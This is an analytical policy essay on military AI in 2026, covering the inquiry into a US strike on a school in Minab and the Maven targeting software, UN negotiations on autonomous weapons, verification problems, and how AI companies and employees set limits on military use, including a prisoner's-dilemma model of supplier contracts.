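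In March, Central Command appointed a general from outside the command to investigate the deadly strike on an Iranian school. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to share the truth "when we have it", according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. Officials involved in the investigation have since described a series of smaller errors rather than one disastrous decision.

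One of these errors was in the main US targeting database, which still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated it from the compound by 2017, and that it had a football pitch and play markings by 2018. An American analyst noted changes in 2019, but in a separate system.

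The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting staff used imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. But imagery from early 2019 should have shown the walls and the playground. Perhaps the imagery was older than reported, which would be a data error, or someone misread it, which would be a human error. The Pentagon could probably settle the matter by releasing the imagery's date.

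Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) makes a more damaging claim: senior commanders bypassed database warnings that their intelligence was out of date. The claim warrants caution because Press TV is an Iranian state outlet summarizing a CNN report. If the claim is true, the command error was at least as serious as the data error.

Reports differ on the timing of the missiles. A photo caption in the Fox News report refers to two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart, but Stewart and Ali, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, cite a munitions expert who thought the school and the neighbouring compound were hit at nearly the same time. The launch records would show whether there was a gap. If it was 40 minutes, investigators should ask whether anyone looked at the damage before the second strike.

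No public official finding confirms that AI contributed to the strike. AI could have contributed in at least three ways, and the evidence for each is different.

- **A model mistook the school for a military building.** No public evidence supports this. The wrong label was already in the database.
- **Staff relied on software to catch old data.** Unnamed officials say that some did rely on Maven for this, but Palantir denies that its software was at fault.
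- **Software removed time in which somebody might have noticed.** Maven reportedly shortened the preparation of targets, but the order for a huge opening attack also hurried the staff, and they might have missed the school without Maven.

The officials say the school's record went into Maven with other potential targets and came out as a recommended target for the first day. They don't say whether a model ranked it, what the screen showed, or who approved it. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but users of such tools often come to expect more than the contract promises. An investigation should find out where the Central Command staff got that expectation, since training or a sales demonstration could have created it.

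Minab is not a clear example of Sparrow's gap, because people cut the civilian-harm team, set the pace of the attack and failed to correct the database. The problem may be that a great many people were each responsible for a small part, and many of them may have broken no rule. A civilian-harm review of each target had become routine but was never mandatory, and nobody carried one out for the school.

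In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It said that the US failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Negligence alone would rarely be enough for a conviction. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the mission cannot make the Pentagon hand over its records. The White House dismissed the report.

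Iran has also turned to the courts. Its vice president for legal affairs, Majid Ansari, said it had submitted evidence in the United States and four European countries and was considering going to the International Criminal Court (ICC), according to *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Immunity rules will probably be the first obstacle to any claim against the United States itself. Neither Iran nor the United States has joined the ICC, so Iran would normally have to accept the court's jurisdiction, which could expose its own conduct to prosecution.

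### What the Pentagon still withholds

The Pentagon does not appear to have published its report on the Iran school strike by early December. In September, officials said the report had been nearly complete for several months. Hegseth's advisers then told staff they intended to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officially, the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing.

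Part of the work may really be unfinished. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a July CNN report that the military had delayed a separate intelligence review. Citing the same report, Sputnik said in *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026) that the department had failed for months to launch the final phase of the probe. The main investigation could therefore be complete even though nobody has finished examining why the database was wrong. Both the investigation and the intelligence review would need to be public for outsiders to understand the strike.

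Congress has pressed the Pentagon to release its findings on the Iran school strike. Lawmakers demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and more than 70 Democrats wrote to Hegseth in October. The House committee's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completion. The Senate's draft would seek to force the release of this and other civilian-harm investigations. The two chambers have not agreed a final text.

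The House deadline has a loophole, because the 30 days don't start while the Pentagon says the investigation is continuing. A fixed calendar date would work better, with an interim report if the investigation isn't finished. The text should also require an unclassified version, since a report to the committee may never reach the public.

The Pentagon has good reasons to keep some details secret. A full report could show an enemy how much detail American satellites can capture or how planners choose the first day's targets. But publishing the date of a photograph, the number of people who reviewed the school and the time they spent on it would reveal much less. In 1988 the Navy published a redacted report on the airliner about seven weeks after shooting it down.

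The Army investigated an Iranian drone strike that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March, and in mid-November it briefed at least three of the families on its findings, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. The nearly 400-page report is heavily redacted and unpublished, and some relatives were dissatisfied. Even so, the briefed families know far more than the families in Minab can learn from the public record.

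### What aviation does differently

Civil aviation has decades of practice learning from fatal mistakes. Under its international rules, set out in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is prevention, and blame belongs in separate proceedings.

| | Civil air accident | Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | An authority independent of the airline | A general whom Central Command appointed from outside its ranks |
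| Others entitled to take part | The states that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft | None known |
| Early findings | A preliminary report to the states involved within 30 days | Accounts from unnamed officials |
| Final report | Public, if possible within 12 months | Unpublished after nine months |

The Minab report would not be late yet by aviation's timetable, but the bigger difference is that an airline cannot withhold a finished report because an election is coming.

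Aviation also learns from near misses. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. A targeting officer who nearly approved a strike on a clinic because of an old map could make a similar report. The incident repository in the Senate's draft bill would include near misses, but it will be of little use if officers expect a report to end their careers.

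The comparison with aviation has limits. Pilots have a strong personal reason to want faults fixed because they are on board, while an officer who approves a wrong target usually faces no physical danger from the mistake. Airlines gain from sharing safety lessons with competitors, but an army that publishes a weakness in its software may help an enemy exploit it.

Armed forces already have a partial answer to this. After a serious crash, the US Air Force normally runs a confidential safety investigation, in which witnesses can speak frankly, and a separate accident investigation, whose report it can release to give families and courts an account of the facts. The Pentagon could do the same for strikes that kill civilians, though this would duplicate some work.

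Secrecy about military AI is a practical problem as well as a moral one. If a screen hid the age of a photograph from Central Command, it may also hide it from an allied army using the same product. Palantir reportedly added checks to Maven after Minab, and they have caught some anomalies. Outsiders can't tell how serious the anomalies were, or whether other users of the software knew to look for them.

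### Who outside can see enough

Most people with the best access to evidence about a strike are in the chain of command or depend on it. The Pentagon's inspector general can read classified files and doesn't answer to the commander who ordered the strike, but works within the department and can be removed by the president. Judges can order disclosure, but may dismiss a case on immunity grounds before they reach the evidence. Journalists have revealed most of what the public knows about Minab, but their sources can't show them everything.

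Suppliers may know a lot about a failure. Palantir employs former senior officers, some with high-level clearances, to keep its software running at Central Command's headquarters. They might be able to explain what Maven displayed and whether it recorded the age of its data, but they also have an interest in showing that the software worked.

Congress could question them, but an executive order of 20 November has made that harder. Contractors must now consult the White House about congressional inquiries and withhold communications that it considers privileged, or risk losing their contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026). The White House argues that the order protects confidential deliberations from congressional overreach. International Business Times UK's *Trump Threatens Federal Contractors With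 'Corporate Death Penalty' for Sharing Information* explains that the order doesn't forbid every disclosure and that no court has tested it. A company that defied a valid subpoena without a lawful claim of privilege could be in contempt of Congress. The new Democratic majorities may therefore get Palantir's evidence after a long legal fight.

A permanent board could prevent that dispute from recurring after every strike. Congress could appoint cleared experts for fixed terms, give them automatic access to the preserved records, and require them to publish an unclassified account by a set date. Commanders would reasonably worry about leaks and about civilians second-guessing decisions made under fire. Limiting the board to preventing future failures, as in aviation, would ease the second worry but leave discipline to the armed forces.

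Families in Minab would have little reason to trust an American board. There is a precedent for involving an outside body. In 1988 the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, ran its own investigation of the airliner shootdown with information from both the United States and Iran. The shootdown fell within its remit because the victims were on a civilian flight, but no comparable agency has a remit that covers deaths at a school.

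## Negotiating international rules

American rules and inquiries don't bind the many other countries buying autonomous weapons. Since 2014 states have discussed common rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with a separate protocol for each problem, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. States choose which protocols to join. Most of the treaty's 128 parties now seem to want a protocol on autonomous weapons, but in November 2026 the parties agreed only to spend two more years writing "an instrument" that may or may not be binding.

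### The Red Cross proposal

Most states in the talks favour a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and set conditions on the rest. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives possible wording for such a treaty. It adds two clauses to a July draft by Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the expert group.

The July draft already banned any autonomous weapon whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It set conditions for all others, including human judgement and control, realistic testing, and predictable selection of targets.

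The ICRC wants to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would cover any weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording close to that of the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which using such a weapon would not seriously risk breaking the law. The software would have to recognise civilians, as well as soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire these weapons.

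The other new clause would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The law of war also allows attacks on objects that are military only because of how someone uses them, such as a warehouse full of rockets. Unlike a tank, such an object can lose its military status when its use changes. A bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon, and a weapon that picks its own targets could easily fail to detect the change.

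Armies could object that their enemies would switch from military trucks to civilian pickups. That is a real disadvantage, but a smaller one than it seems, because an operator could still pick out one pickup for a drone to follow. The army would lose only the use of drones that hunt for pickups by themselves.

### Two standards for human involvement

Campaigners want a treaty to require meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the expert group that a key part of this control is users' "functional understanding" of the weapon, and argued that nobody can be properly accountable for an attack without it. The US standard, appropriate levels of human judgment, leaves more to senior officials.

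The table shows how both standards and the ICRC's text would apply to weapons from earlier examples. The column on meaningful human control is a best guess because the term has no agreed definition.

| Weapon | ICRC's text | Meaningful human control | US standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised turret that shoots down drones | Allowed with conditions | Probably met | Allowed |
| The same turret, set to fire at people | Banned | Campaigners would ban it | Possible after senior review |
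| Drone that follows one chosen truck after jamming | Not an autonomous weapon | Probably met | Allowed |
| Drone that hunts tanks on an empty desert road | Allowed with conditions | Met if the area and time are small enough | Possible after senior review |
| Drone that hunts tanks in a town | Probably banned | Not met | Possible after senior review, if lawful |
| Drone that hunts pickups carrying soldiers | Banned | Probably not met | Possible after senior review, if lawful |

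The standards lead to the same result for most defensive weapons and for weapons that follow a target someone chose. They differ most over weapons that find their own targets where civilians are present. Choosing the town, the hour and the type of tank might satisfy an American official, but meaningful human control would also require someone to know enough about each likely strike to foresee its effects.

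American officials have long objected to the word "control" because close control doesn't guarantee good results. A pilot who aims every bomb by hand may kill more civilians than a well-tested weapon that aims itself. This is a fair objection to requiring manual control, but it doesn't justify launching a weapon without knowing roughly what it will hit.

The negotiators gradually moved away from the campaigners' phrase. By September 2025 they were arguing over "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). A year later, UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed a side event with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

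### What the experts adopted in September

On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted a set of elements by consensus, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. In den Bosch presented them to diplomats the following week, in a session that the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records in a machine-made transcript. He listed:

- a description of lethal autonomous weapons
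- a statement that international humanitarian law applies to them, with related prohibitions
- a requirement for control and human judgment, with measures to put it into practice
- steps to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life
- measures on responsibility and accountability

The description could matter a great deal if negotiators keep it. In another UN transcript, from the last day of the experts' talks, in den Bosch explained that it depends on what a weapon *can* do. The group had considered and rejected definitions based on the weapon's purpose. The description therefore covers a drone even when its search function is switched off, as the HALO Act would. Like Directive 3000.09, it treats a weapon as autonomous if it selects its own targets within a class, but not if it attacks a particular formation that its users have identified.

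The rest of the text is weaker than the July draft. Brazil complained that references to reliability, predictability and traceability had been removed, and that the final version did not recognise the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Mexico wanted firmer provisions against bias, and Panama wanted guidance on how to exercise control in practice. Austria blamed "a few delegations" for demanding fundamental changes at the last minute. France and Spain said that the two-part approach had survived, but Cuba listed it among the omissions.

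Predictability is probably the most serious loss, because an operator can't control a weapon without some idea of what it will do. The text still requires that users can understand a weapon's anticipated effects, which may partly overlap with predictability. Italy describes the text as also letting people exercise control "directly or indirectly", so a government could argue that writing a weapon's software was indirect control.

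### What the major powers argued

Russia made the clearest case against new rules. It told the September meeting that existing law fully covers these weapons and that it had seen no convincing argument for further limits. It also claimed that the weapons could reduce harm in war, and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control.

The United States was more positive about the text. It praised the description and the paragraphs on human judgment, then asked for several more years to work out how existing law applies and when states should review modified weapons. It also suggested that states voluntarily compare their practices. At that meeting it did not rule out an instrument or call for a binding one.

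China supported developing rules within the CCW, provided that everyone could accept the next mandate, but this leaves unclear what it wants the rules to say. In a 2022 paper, China had proposed banning "unacceptable" weapons, whose features included complete autonomy and no means of stopping an attack. If a weapon must have every feature on China's list to count as unacceptable, the ban would cover almost no weapons that an army would want to buy.

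India called the elements a strong and balanced foundation but wanted more time for discussion. It warned against stigmatising a technology or creating parallel sets of rules, and pointed out that states face different security threats.

In November, Israel opposed the push for binding rules, but reports of the conference don't explain why. In earlier rounds, its diplomats had argued that existing law was adequate and that autonomous weapons could be more precise than the alternatives.

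### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Support for a treaty had grown quickly before the review conference. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026) reports that 42 states called for urgent action in September 2025. By August 2026, more than 70 states, including 66 CCW parties, were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that the conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights. Several formal meetings were cancelled after Russia objected over procedure, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Much of the bargaining then took place without campaigners or other observers present. The parties never reviewed how well the convention was working.

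Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). A clear majority backed a slower plan for a binding protocol by 2028. Around 100 countries supported binding rules on a fairly short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to a Reuters report that Khaama Press summarised.

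The most detailed account of what happened next is Løvold's (2026) *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He works for Lex International, which favours a treaty. By Thursday evening, he writes, other states had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday the term "framework protocol" appeared on the screen, but few people seemed to know what it meant. The majority then made repeated concessions, and by about two in the morning the text referred only to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three the text contained neither, and the mandate was to "elaborate" an instrument.

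Løvold also blames the United States in his headline, and says it weakened the text earlier in the week. But in describing the last night, he attributes the final objections only to Russia. It is unclear whether the United States would have accepted the two o'clock text if Russia had.

The new mandate goes further than the old one, which asked the experts only for "a set of elements of an instrument", as quoted in a 2025 UN document. In 2027 and 2028 they are to write the instrument itself and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding text was "still open", according to A News. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity.

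The group will also be short of time. At the old rate of ten days a year, it would have 20 days for the whole task. The United States said that writing an instrument would almost certainly take more sessions each year than before. Panama thought that if states weren't going to negotiate, five days would be plenty.

### Whether existing law is enough

Nobody in these talks claims that autonomous weapons are exempt from the law. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to the commander who launches one, and a weapons review should stop any weapon that soldiers can't use lawfully. On this view, sending a tank-hunting drone into a crowded market is already illegal, and a second law against it would add little. Detailed rules might also become outdated, or ban a weapon that would have killed fewer civilians than artillery.

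Treaty supporters reply that the old rules were written for human attackers and leave too much undecided. A commander must take feasible precautions, but the law doesn't specify how large an area a drone may search or how old the commander's information may be. Austria fears "a myriad of national approaches". Existing law also permits attacks on enemy soldiers with any lawful weapon, so banning machines from selecting people to kill would require a new rule.

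Türkiye joined the September consensus on condition that words such as "must" reflect only the duties each state already has. It noted that it had never joined Additional Protocol I and declined to accept that the elements reflect customary law binding on every state. Its position unintentionally gives some support to the case for the treaty, because telling governments to obey existing law won't produce a common standard if they disagree about what that law requires of them.

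The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is a useful precedent. General law already banned weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but states still adopted the protocol, before such lasers were in wide use. It set a clear ban in place of an argument about how much suffering was necessary.

The United States has asked for more work on how the law applies, which suggests that it also finds the law unclear in places. The two sides may therefore be closer than their speeches imply. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) similarly argues that talk of "ban or bust" can hide what states agree on. Switzerland has said it would accept a mix of legally binding and political commitments. States could then make the ban on unpredictable weapons binding, since most say the law already contains one, and leave technical guidance on testing in a document that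 experts could update.

### Going around the consensus rule

Parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal that the other 127 support. A state can avoid being bound by a protocol by declining to join it, but it uses the veto to stop the others from agreeing on a rule that might later shame it or influence how courts and allies interpret the law.

Defenders of the rule say it keeps the countries that make the weapons from leaving the negotiations. Singapore told the September meeting that a treaty without them would hardly be effective. But the rule also makes progress very slow. The CCW's last new limits on weapons date from the mid-1990s, though it added a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003.

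Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a special conference on a new protocol. The conference would still have to decide whether it could adopt the text by a vote, and Russia would presumably insist on consensus there too.

The UN General Assembly already decides resolutions on autonomous weapons by vote. Its first, in December 2023, passed by 152 votes to 4, with Russia and India among those against. Another passed by 166 to 3 in December 2024. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee that called for negotiations on an instrument. These resolutions are not binding, but the Assembly can also start treaty talks. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and the Assembly adopted it by a vote a few days later.

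Willing states could also negotiate outside the UN, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 after disappointing talks in the CCW. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined neither treaty. Even so, members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, most countries that once made mines have stopped, and recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013. The stigma against mines also influenced countries outside the treaty, and the United States hardly used anti-personnel mines for decades.

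But both treaties have proved weakest when states feared for their survival. Russia has used mines and cluster munitions heavily in Ukraine, and the United States sent Ukraine both. Lithuania left the cluster-munition treaty in 2025, then left the landmine treaty, as did Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland. All five countries feel threatened by Russia.

An autonomous weapons treaty would probably face that pressure from the start. Many generals in the 1990s thought they could manage without landmines, while today's commanders see autonomy as the way to overcome jamming. A treaty without the major powers could still influence arms makers in countries that joined and lead allies to raise difficult questions before a joint operation. I doubt it would stop Russia or the United States from building a weapon they thought they needed.

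A narrower ban on autonomous weapons has a better chance of being adopted. For example, a ban only on those that target people would let armies keep their anti-drone turrets and tank-hunting drones, so more of them might accept it.

### Voluntary promises

Governments have made more general promises about military AI outside the CCW. In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. These states promise to review the legality of AI weapons, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train staff to avoid automation bias, test systems throughout their lives, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control of nuclear decisions, but the final text of November 2023 omits this.

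The declaration's main advantage is that it covers decision-support software as well as weapons. But it has no inspectors or penalties, and it leaves each state to judge its own conduct. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) notes that states still lack any shared framework for assessing the risks of military AI.

The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits have lost support. China endorsed the statement from the first summit, held in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, more than 60 countries signed a "Blueprint for Action", including the United States but not China, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The third summit, held in La Coruña in February 2026, was supposed to turn principles into action, according to The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026). Only 35 of the 85 countries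 there signed its "Pathways to Action", and neither the United States nor China did.

Signatures may have fallen because the later texts were more demanding. A government can endorse "responsible" AI without changing anything, but critics can check whether it has followed a list of practical steps. The change of American government between the second and third summits may also explain part of the drop.

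### Checking a software setting

Arms control is easiest when inspectors can count what a treaty limits. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, and an inspector can watch workers cut up a bomber. But a drone that follows a truck chosen by its operator may look exactly like one that searches for trucks itself, with the same camera, motor and chip. An army could show inspectors 10,000 drones with the search function removed, then restore it with a software update after the inspectors left.

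Reading the source code would help only if inspectors could be sure that the same code was running in battle. States also have good reason to keep the code secret, because an enemy who knows how a drone recognises trucks can learn to fool it. Türkiye said in September that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data.

Investigators can't learn much from the wreckage after an attack either. They may find that a drone's link was jammed when it hit a truck, but not whether an operator had chosen that truck beforehand.

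Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). For each attack, an army would keep a sealed record of the video and the operator's commands. A computer would turn the record into a short code, known as a hash, which changes if anyone alters the record even slightly. The army would deposit the code with an international body at the time of the attack, without revealing the record. If another state later challenged the strike, the army would hand over the record and the body would check whether it produced the same code.

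This scheme would make it very hard to invent an operator after the fact. It wouldn't detect a record that an army faked before depositing the code, or drones that an army left out. It also couldn't show whether the operator had thought about the target or just pressed a button.

Rules about targets, such as the ICRC's two clauses, are easier to check than a general requirement for human control. If one side's drones kept hitting individual soldiers in areas where jamming had cut every link, outsiders would have good reason to suspect a violation, though not proof of one.

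A treaty can be useful even if verification is weak. The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspections, and armies have largely kept to it. But they had little to gain by cheating, whereas an army that secretly turned on its drones' search function could gain a lot. States could start by sharing information that doesn't reveal any code, such as how they review these weapons and how many they have rejected.

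### The software a treaty would miss

Even a strict treaty with perfect inspections would not cover the AI that armed forces seem to use most in targeting today. The experts' description covers systems that can identify, select *and* engage a target. The Maven Smart System falls outside it because a crew fires the weapon, even if an officer checked the target only briefly.

There is a reasonable argument for keeping decision-support systems out of negotiations on autonomous weapons. Those negotiations have already lasted more than a decade, and adding every map, database and chatbot at a headquarters would give opponents many more reasons to delay. It is also hard to write a rule for decision support that wouldn't cover ordinary software such as spreadsheets.

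A treaty that restricted only autonomous weapons could encourage armies to add a person who approves whatever the software suggests, and then claim to have complied. The Swedish research institute SIPRI (2025) warned that states may be missing a chance to connect the talks on autonomous weapons with wider discussions of military AI. The wider discussions have grown since 2023 in the UN General Assembly and Security Council, according to SIPRI's 2026 yearbook.

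A rule for decision support could apply to the attack instead of the software. States could agree to require an independent second source before attacking any building that is not military by nature, whether the target came from an analyst or a computer. They could adopt this as a shared interpretation of the duty of precaution without waiting for the CCW.

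## What companies and civil society can agree on together

Companies and campaigners could also agree on limits without waiting for governments. They already have several joint bodies, but most have avoided the question of which military uses a supplier should allow.

### Who has taken a position

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023 to work on the safety of frontier models. Technology companies set up the Partnership on AI in 2016, and its members also include universities and civil-society groups. Neither organisation appears to have published a position on permitted military uses, perhaps because some of their members compete for the same defence contracts.

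Trade associations spoke up in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, but on a narrower question. On 4 March 2026 the Information Technology Industry Council wrote to Pete Hegseth that it was concerned about a supply-chain risk designation "in response to a procurement dispute" (Freifeld, *Exclusive-Big Tech group tells Pentagon's Hegseth they are 'concerned'*, 2026). The letter didn't name Anthropic. The council's members include OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). The council and three other associations later filed a joint brief in the California case. According to a statement from TechNet, one of the four, they argued that companies need "stable rules, predictable terms" to sell to the government, a position that even a company willing to build autonomous weapons could support.

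Employees went further. In an open letter called *We Will Not Be Divided*, they asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to refuse two uses: domestic mass surveillance and “autonomously killing people without human oversight”, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The Decoder counted nearly 50 signatories from OpenAI and 175 from Google early on. By 4 March there were 100 from OpenAI and 857 from Google, according to ZDNet Korea's *앤트로픽 퇴출 역풍...구글·오픈AI, 군사적 활용 반대 한 목소리*. The Google signatories made up fewer than one in 200 of the company's staff, although AI researchers are harder to replace than most employees.

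More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same red lines. Workers at Amazon and Microsoft signed similar letters, according to HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*. Dean was among more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees who backed Anthropic in court, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon deal.

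In April, Google staff sent Sundar Pichai a letter opposing all classified work. The signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to The Next Web.

The Stop Killer Robots campaign mainly asks states to create new international law, though it also has material for tech workers. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, issued in June 2026 by a wider group of organisations and individuals, addresses companies directly. It calls on them and on states to stop supplying AI for the kill chain, including decision-support systems and large language models. This would rule out using a model to rank 80 targets for an officer, which the main suppliers' terms appear to allow.

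Company staff and campaigners both oppose machines that kill without human oversight. They have not agreed on AI decision support, which armed forces seem to use much more in targeting than such machines.

### Whether safety commitments cover the military

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest.

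The accord, as worded in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, has no rule for military use and doesn't exempt it from the controls. It applies to “every company that is training and deploying frontier models”, and a model on a classified network is certainly deployed. Read literally, the accord would require an external auditor to check the controls on classified networks too. But it doesn't provide for security clearances, and the signatories may never have intended it to cover such networks.

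The accord also asks companies to make sure that their models don't hack systems "in unintended ways". This promise covers an agent that hacks a system without being told to, but not one ordered to break into an enemy network, because its users intend the attack. Palantir, the company behind the main US targeting system, has promised nothing under the accord. Its Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

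Other commitments have similar gaps. In Seoul in 2024, companies including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, but set no separate rules for military customers. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that US officials discussed another voluntary framework with the large AI companies in August 2026 but have kept it private.

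Governments have a reason to keep defence out of civilian rules, since armed forces have their own law and secrets. But the UN talks on autonomous weapons leave out decision-support software, so a model that helps choose targets can fall outside both the main civilian AI law and the main arms negotiations.

### Why companies drop limits they would like to keep

Suppose two companies, A and B, sell equally good models to one army, and both would prefer a contract that forbids mass domestic surveillance. If both insist on the limit, they share the work and each gets 3 points. If only one drops it, that company wins the whole contract and gets 4, while the other gets 0. If both drop it, they share the work without the limit, and each gets 1. In each cell, company A's points come first.

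| | B insists | B drops the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A insists | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A drops the limit | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to insist on the limit, A gets 3 by insisting too and 4 by dropping it. If A expects B to drop the limit, A gets 0 by insisting and 1 by dropping it too. A does better by dropping the limit in both cases, and B is in the same position. So both drop it and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had insisted. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

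A promise to keep a shared standard doesn't change these numbers. The companies would need a penalty of more than 1 point for breaking it. With a penalty of 2, a company that dropped the limit alone would get 2 points instead of 4, and if both dropped it, each would get −1 instead of 1. Insisting on the limit would then be the better choice whatever the other company did. The penalty could be a fine or the loss of customers or staff.

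If a law bans the use for everybody, no company can drop the limit, so each gets a payoff of 3. The army can achieve the same effect by writing the limit into every supplier's contract, because then no company can win business by giving it up. But the army can also use its buying power to prevent such limits, as Hegseth did in January 2026 when he required "any lawful use" in every AI contract. If he enforced that strictly, a company that insisted on the limit would get a payoff of 0 even if its rival insisted too.

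Companies that expect to bid against each other for years have another reason to keep the limit. Suppose that once either drops it, neither insists on it again. The company that drops it first gains 1 point now and loses 2 in every later round. If *w* is how much each round counts compared with the one before, the total loss is 2*w*/(1 − *w*), which exceeds the gain when *w* is above one third. So even fairly impatient companies could keep the limit, provided that each finds out quickly when the other drops it, which secret contracts make difficult.

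### Testing the game against 2026

*We Will Not Be Divided* described the problem slightly differently, claiming that the Pentagon's strategy “only works if none of us know where the others stand” (quoted in The News International's *Google, OpenAI employees call for military AI restrictions*). That is wrong in a single round of the game above, because a company that knows its rival will insist on the limit still does better by dropping it.

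The letter would be right if dropping the limit alone hurt the company that did it. Suppose resignations and angry customers reduce that company's payoff from 4 to 2, but do no extra harm when both companies drop the limit, because the customers have nowhere else to go. Each company would then prefer to insist on the limit if it trusted the other to do the same, and exchanging information could save the limit.

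There is some evidence of such a loss. Removals of the ChatGPT app jumped by 295% within a day of the news of OpenAI's deal, according to figures from the market researcher Sensor Tower reported by ZDNet Korea, and Claude became the top free app in Apple's US store. But one day's figures don't show a lasting loss. Anthropic's payoff for insisting wasn't zero either. It lost military work, but it went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker.

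The events of late February only partly fit the game. On 26 February, Sam Altman wrote to OpenAI's staff that the dispute was "an issue for the whole industry" and that OpenAI shared the same main red lines. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that he still wanted a deal for classified work, and OpenAI signed one on 27 February. Its choice mattered a great deal because xAI had already dropped the limit, but Grok couldn't fully replace Claude.

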